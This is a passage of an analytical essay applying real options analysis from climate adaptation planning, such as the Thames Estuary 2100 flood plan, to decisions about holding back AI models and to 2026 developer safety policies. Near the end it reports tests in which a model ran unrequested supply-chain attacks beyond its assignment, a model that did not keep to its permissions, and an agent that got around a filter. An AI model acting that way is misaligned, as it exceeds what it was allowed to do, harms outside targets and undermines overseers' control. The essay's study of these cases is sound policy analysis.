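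Kwakkel (2020) argued in *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning* that the method is unsuitable for such decisions. One objection is that option value depends on the baseline plan used for comparison, which is usually unclear. The release example has the same problem, since the value of learning is 6 or 4 depending on the baseline. But a planner who compares whole plans would make the same choice either way.

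Kwakkel also objected that the expected value over several scenarios may not occur in any of them. The expected value of 8 is an example, since a developer who holds gets either 10 or 0. But this objection applies to averages in general, so someone who accepts expected values elsewhere has little reason to reject them here.

His more serious objection is that the weights analysts assign to climate scenarios are meaningless over such long periods. *Real options for coastal adaptation*, from the Australian information service CoastAdapt, similarly points out that the method assumes that the uncertainty may resolve over time.

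Wreford, Dittrich and van der Pol (2020), in *The added value of real options analysis for climate change adaptation*, favour a version of the method that values flexibility in each scenario separately, without combining the results into one precise figure. In the release example, a developer who holds the model back and learns the truth gives up 10 if it is safe and avoids a loss of 60 if it is harmful. A regulator can compare these two figures without knowing any probabilities. The remaining disagreement is about whether the probability of harm is above the one-in-seven threshold found earlier.

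Planners have relied on real options analysis for actual decisions. Stroombergen and Lawrence (2022), in *A novel illustration of real options analysis*, describe a flood plan and a coastal strategy in New Zealand that both looked 100 years ahead. In each case, planners combined the analysis with adaptive pathways, which are sequences of measures with conditions for moving from one to the next. Stroombergen and Lawrence conclude that the method was fit for purpose, although they appear to be judging work they took part in.

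A full real options analysis is too expensive for most local projects. Guthrie (2023), in *Simplified real options analysis for climate change adaptation*, calculated the best policy for three typical projects and tested six simpler rules against it. Flexibility had significant value in all three. No single threshold for building was right, because the level of benefits at which the government should build changed over time and depended heavily on how fast the planner thought the climate was changing. But the simple rules captured most of the gains for typical projects.

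Guthrie finds that planners who use ordinary cost-benefit analysis should evaluate a project at fixed intervals, and should not reopen a delayed project early just because its benefits have risen. This is probably because ordinary analysis ignores the value of waiting and approves a project as soon as its benefits exceed its costs, so evaluating it more often leads planners to build too soon. Fixed intervals partly correct this by making them wait.

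Another simple rule did even better. The planner builds only if building now is worth more than committing to build on any of a few fixed later dates. This rule would fail in the release example, where releasing now is worth 4, committing to release a period later is worth 2, and holding with full learning is worth 8. The planner would release now, because the rule counts the value of postponement but leaves out what the planner might learn by waiting. A rule that works for drains, whose benefits tend to grow as a city and its rainfall grow, may not suit a decision in which the whole gain from waiting comes from the chance to learn bad news before acting.

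The numbers are also more useful for ruling out plans than for choosing one. *Real options analysis*, a guide from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), describes a study of dams on the Blue Nile, which found that no plan was best in every climate. The study could only identify designs that coped with poor conditions and could still benefit from good ones.

London's flood plan shows how regular reviews can change a policy's deadlines. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, set dates for raising defences and for deciding how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), officials check indicators of change after five years and review the whole plan after ten, then repeat the cycle. The first full review, described in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*,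 moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050 and the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040.

The 2012 plan favoured two options for the barrier. The review found that all the options were now much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency kept every option open. This makes sense because new evidence is most likely to change a choice between options of similar value. Similarly, learning is worth most in the release example when an uninformed developer would be indifferent.

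Planners also learned that acting takes longer than they had thought. They now allow 10 to 15 years, instead of five, to plan the defences downstream of the barrier, and want a decision on the barrier itself 30 years before it has to be working. The last safe date for a decision depends on how long it takes to carry out. AI regulators have a similar problem if they need a new law, trained inspectors or a tested safeguard before they can act.

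Keeping a choice open also has ongoing drawbacks. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that higher seas will force the present barrier to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and disrupts shipping. Raising the upstream defences allows the barrier to let higher tides through and stay reliable for longer, so part of the money spent raising them pays for time to decide.

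AI policy differs from flood planning on the Thames, where tide gauges record sea level continuously, planners have no competitors, and a review every five years is frequent enough. A five-year review of AI rules would miss several generations of models. AI policy can still follow the Thames plan in naming beforehand the indicators that would change it. The plan's managers did change its dates, by 10 and 15 years.

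### Who would act on bad news

The case for waiting depends on the developer being willing to stop after bad news. In the release example, if tests would find half of real harms, the developer has to be willing to stop after at least two in three bad results for waiting to be worthwhile. Events at AI companies in 2026 give some evidence about how willing developers are to stop.

On 24 February, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell short. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic attributed the change to the ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that one company might be unable to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that describes the strictest standard for protecting model weights as currently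 impossible.

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors. Under the July version of its policy, if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

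The hold can therefore end because the company has learned that the model is safe enough, or because a rival has caught up, whatever the tests show. If a rival has an 80 per cent chance of catching up by the time bad news arrives, and Anthropic would go ahead in that case, Anthropic would act on the news only one time in five. In the release example, even perfect tests would then not justify waiting.

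Anthropic's defence is that a careful developer that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research. As the earlier analysis of rivals showed, this is a good reason to go ahead only if staying at the frontier makes the outcome safer. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. That is some evidence that others follow its example, but that first policy included a commitment to pause.

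Critics and defenders disagree about how firm that commitment was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change abandoned, among other things, a promise not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. If so, outsiders who treated the pause as certain overestimated its value.

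Anthropic no longer wanted to keep its old policy once it got closer to having to apply it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem describes a rule that a regulator would keep, but only where there is no competition, and competition was one of Anthropic's main reasons for changing its policy. In May 2025, the company did add stricter safeguards without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold, but it could do so at reasonable cost and without pausing.

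OpenAI held back some of a model's capabilities instead of the whole model. On 1 September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the level above "High". According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

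OpenAI hosts the model, so it can withdraw access, but that would not undo a cyberattack the model had already helped with. The restriction is therefore mainly justified by the harm it could prevent in the first period. It also lets OpenAI learn how vetted users employ the tools. On 28 September AISI reported tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers without being asked, compared with 6 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). That result is most relevant to the people who receive the model with fewer safeguards, and it is a reason to widen access more slowly. The value of the staged rollout depends on whether OpenAI acts on such evidence.

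OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back a model because of bad test results. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

If OpenAI trains the model to pass the tests it failed, passing them would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so the company would need new tests, not used in training, to decide whether to end that hold. OpenAI also made the decision in the same month that it paused work on its most capable models after an agent got around a filter, when a release would have been unusually awkward. This is only one case, and a developer about to be overtaken by a rival might decide differently.

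An open letter in July 2026 asked for tools to pace AI development. These tools would not restrain development by themselves, but a government may be unable to restrain it without them. Gan's list of possible rules shows what regulators would have to observe. A regulator that sets minimum shares of computing power for safety research must be able to tell what each developer's chips are being used for. One that makes developers use older models for their AI research must know which models they use. A ceiling on danger requires outside assessors who can estimate the danger, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

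The value of building the tools in advance depends on how likely the government is to use them. Suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance of facing a choice like the release example, in which holding with full learning is worth 4 more than releasing at once, and could not enforce a hold without the tools. If it would use them half the time when it faced that choice, they are worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4, but they are worth nothing if it would always let the release go ahead.
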